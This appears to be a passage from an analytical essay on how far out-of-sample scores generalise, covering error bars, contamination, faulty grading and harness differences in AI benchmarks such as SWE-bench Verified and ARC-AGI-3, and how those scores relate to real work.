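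Einsiedler instead scores a theory before anyone fits it to the data in question. Economists who use a theory already have some idea of plausible values for its parameters, and Einsiedler treats those values as part of the theory. Both measures then average over parameter values from the earlier literature.

The paper applies this to three theories of how people value lotteries. Expected utility theory weights the value of each prize by its probability. In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Disappointment aversion gives extra weight to results that fall short of expectations. The data are the guaranteed amounts of money that people considered as good as particular lotteries.

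The theories' equations ruled out little conceivable behaviour, and most of the restrictions came from the usual parameter values. For lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness when it used those values, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. Prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and much more accurate. Neither disappointment aversion nor expected utility did better than prospect theory on restrictiveness or accuracy.

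Einsiedler also asks researchers to declare which situations a theory covers, which is close to what Yarkoni wants from verbal claims. However, the scores depend on some judgement, because someone has to choose which made-up behaviour to use and which earlier studies define the plausible values. The usual values for prospect theory suited gains better than losses.

A high score on both measures does not show that a theory has the causes right. In the vocabulary example, a researcher could state in advance that the standardised score equals 0.27 times the number of books. This rule has no adjustable parameters, so it excludes almost every other pattern, and its completeness on new families would be 81%. A test would reveal the causal error only if it included families who had been given books.

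## What benchmark scores of AI systems generalise to

The main out-of-sample test in AI research is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule and usually a public ranking of models. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the American defence agency DARPA made the method standard in the late 1980s, after researchers had failed to keep grand promises about translating languages and recognising objects. DARPA began funding work on specific problems with public training data, and judged each system on data withheld from its builders.

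A benchmark score of 80% shows only that a model got 80% of the benchmark's tasks right. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what a researcher must assume to conclude more. A generalisation inference extends the score to other questions from the same source. It requires test data that had no influence on the model and a large enough random sample of questions. An extrapolation inference extends the score to other tests of the same ability, with different questions or scoring rules. For language models, it must also cover different prompts, tools and software connecting the model to the task. A conceptualisation inference goes from the tests to the ability they are meant to measure, such as image classification or software engineering. It requires tasks and scoring that capture what people mean by that ability.

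Psychologists similarly ask whether a result holds for other people like those tested, for other words and laboratories, and for memory in general.

### Error bars for a score

Benchmark questions are a sample in the same way as the words or faces in an experiment. If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

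For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because hard questions lower both scores. Suppose one model scores 82% and the other 80%, with only the higher-scoring model right on 6% of the questions and only the other right on 4%. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 if each model had answered a separate random set of questions. Even so, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

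The formula treats the questions as independent, but many benchmarks draw groups of questions from the same source. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each of its 500 tasks gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check the result. The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, so a claim about Python projects in general is based on a sample of 12.

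If the true success rate varies between projects with variance τ², and each of G projects supplies the same number of tasks, the standard error becomes

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{G}+\frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{n}}$$

If success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across projects, a score of 80% on tasks from 12 projects has a standard error of 3.4 points instead of 1.8, and the interval runs from about 73% to 87%. Adding more tasks from the same 12 projects could not reduce the standard error below 2.9 points.

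Rerunning the model does not solve this problem either. Many models give different answers to the same question on different runs, and averaging over runs removes this noise but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. If this noise accounts for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.16, unlimited reruns on 500 independent questions would lower the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.4 points.

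### When the training data include the answers

An error bar is valid only if the test is out of sample. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's questions or their solutions, a form of leakage called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks come from public projects whose fixes are already published. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high. In its own tests, Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project and blocks internet access so a model cannot look up the human solution. This prevents copying during the test but doesn't remove fixes from the training data. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, citing contamination and faulty grading in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

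A little contamination can distort a benchmark score more than sampling error does. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the kind of task in a benchmark, but has memorised the solutions to a random 20% of the test. It will score 60% on the unfamiliar tasks and 100% on the memorised ones, or 68% overall. The standard error for 500 independent tasks is about two points, so the model would look clearly better than an uncontaminated one with a true rate of 63%, and a larger test would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

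### Rebuilt and hidden test sets

Even without contamination, researchers may gradually overfit a public test set by keeping whichever methods score well on it.

The best-known test of this used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new version of its test set by following the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, and newer, more accurate models lost less. If overfitting had caused the drop, newer models should have lost at least as much as older ones, so Recht and colleagues attributed it to small differences in how they had collected the photographs. This is distribution shift, a difference between the source of a model's training data and the source of the cases it is later used on.

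Freiesleben and Zezulka report that two more recent image collections, LAIONet (2025) and ImageNot (2026), also produced much lower scores but stable rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt also took six well-known algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them on ImageNot instead, and found similar gains. This is good evidence that researchers had discovered better methods and had not just adapted to one set of photographs.

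The image study is weaker evidence about language models. Its researchers could keep the test photographs out of the training data, but developers who train on much of the public web may include a benchmark unintentionally. Some may include more of it than others, which could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. The evidence from SWE-bench Verified shows that contamination has happened, but not how many points it added to each model's score.

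Hidden questions offer better protection. The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of unfamiliar visual puzzles that people can solve without training, and the organisers report record scores only on sets they have not published (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition score on one of these sets, for ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Competitors could not have memorised the unpublished answers, so most of this rise must reflect better systems. However, the same designers made the hidden and public puzzles, and competitors have had plenty of time to learn their style, so high scores show only that systems can solve new puzzles of the same kind.

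### When the grading is wrong

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its earlier model o3 had not consistently solved. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only solutions that followed one reading of a vague instruction.

That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail faulty tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The developers had tried to prevent such faults by having three people check every task. Some correct solutions will pass a faulty test by luck, but a model that scores far above 84% may have learned what particular tests require, possibly through contamination.

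An audit of failures cannot find tests that are too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a program) that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have turned down many of them. Four reviewers are too few to give a precise rate for software in general, but their reviews show that even a small repair can pass the tests without being good enough to use. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

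Tests that are too strict lower the score, and tests that are too lenient raise it. The two errors might cancel in the total, but a developer could not rely on the result, because the tests would fail some good work and pass some bad work.

Replacing the benchmark has not solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a similar audit then found faults in it too. Better models probably explain much of such a large rise, but the scores alone don't show how much of it came from contamination.

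### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but it scored 70.3% when the organisers tested it in their standard setup. Other models show similar gaps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, and Faisal reports the rest.

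| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, after each turn, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the older parts of a long session. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its software and token limits and retested the main models.

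The setup can also change how much other choices matter. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. An estimate of the effect of reasoning effort from one setup would therefore have been badly wrong for the other.

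A model therefore has no single score on ARC-AGI-3, and averaging 70.3% and 100% would not give a meaningful one, because nobody uses a setup halfway between the two. ARC Prize now publishes both figures and says they measure different things. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A company that plans to use those features would usually want the adapted score when choosing a model.

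Identical conditions can still be unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the organisers had used an older type of connection that lacked features available for a competitor's models. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

The clearest mistake is to compare scores across setups. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the adapted one. That difference reflects both a better model and a better setup, so it does not measure the progress between the two models. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

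### From the task to the ability

A score can be accurate, and hold up in every reasonable setup, without measuring the ability that people associate with it. ImageNet's scoring rule, for example, counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could label a picture of a miniature schnauzer as a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and receive full marks. A model whose guesses were two other breeds of schnauzer and some objects visible in the street behind the dog would receive none.

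Psychologists recognise that a test can measure an ability badly either because it leaves out important parts of the ability or because its scores depend on something irrelevant. SWE-bench Verified has both flaws as a measure of software engineering. Brand and Denain describe its tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar projects, so it leaves out most of what engineers do, including deciding what to build. Its scores also depend partly on irrelevant details. Epoch AI notes that a model can make a sound change and still fail because it renamed a function that the tests refer to.

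The widest gap of this kind is between ARC-AGI-3 and artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently, does not accept that conclusion. It regards the result as real progress towards generalisation, and the evidence is strong. In the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels where the two were compared. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

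Freiesleben and Zezulka say that for broad abilities, such as moral reasoning or understanding other minds, researchers also need a theory of the ability and of how it produces the behaviour in the test. Tests designed for people come with some theory and decades of data, but both are about people. Someone who does well on a law exam can usually read a calendar or notice that a client is upset, so an examiner doesn't need to test those skills. Researchers can't assume that abilities go together in the same way in a language model.

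### Real work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, to see how well such scores carry over to a real job. Hong graded the work by the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard on any task.

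Models that tie on an index can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found this with the two companies' previous models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks. With ImageNet scores, the rankings carried over best to other tests, but for general-purpose models, even the ranking can depend on which tasks a researcher includes.

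*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why AI systems do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Developers sometimes train models for the test, and designers often choose a difficulty that will separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. Benchmarks also tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. These tasks are not a random sample of anyone's job, so error bars calculated from them don't show how uncertain we should be about performance on work that is hard to grade, such as planning a research project.

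Epoch AI's tasks have a similar limitation, because they all come from one research organisation. The 17-point gap is good evidence that the index misses something, but it does not show that Claude Fable 5.2 would be better in a hospital or a law firm. The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often human judges rate a model's work on a real freelance project as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model since replaced by newer versions. The best rate was 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index first appeared. Progress on real work has therefore also been fast, but it started from a much lower level than most benchmark scores would suggest.

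### How far the analogy with psychology goes

Yarkoni's argument applies to benchmarks with little change. Questions, prompts and setups all vary, and a researcher who uses one prompt and one setup cannot tell how much of the score is due to them. Yarkoni had to assume how much verbal overshadowing differs between videos, but researchers can often measure directly how much a language model's score varies between prompts. Asking 500 questions in 20 wordings each takes 10,000 answers, and fatigue and memory of earlier versions do not affect the model's answers.

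Long tasks cost more to run. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so most researchers could not afford to repeat them in hundreds of setups.

It is also less clear what corresponds to a sample of people when the subjects are AI systems. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave a psychological questionnaire to four models, the newest from 2024. Changing the random seed, or the temperature setting that controls randomness, hardly changed the answers. To get more variety, they began each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. This let them use psychologists' statistical tests, but the variation came from their procedure, not from differences between individuals. A thousand runs of one model are closer to a thousand trials with one person than to a thousand people. They are enough for a claim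 about that model, but a claim about language models in general needs many models, and those that share training data or methods count for less than the same number of independent ones.

The other important difference is how quickly the subject of study changes. A finding about human memory may stay useful for decades. On the Epoch AI tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026, and by November their successors were 17 points apart. A model may go out of use before a careful study of its sensitivity to prompts is published. Evaluators can deal with this by writing the whole comparison, including its range of questions, wordings and setups, as a program and rerunning it on each new version. They would still have to replace questions that had become public, and check by hand that the grading worked for models able to find solutions its designers had not expected.
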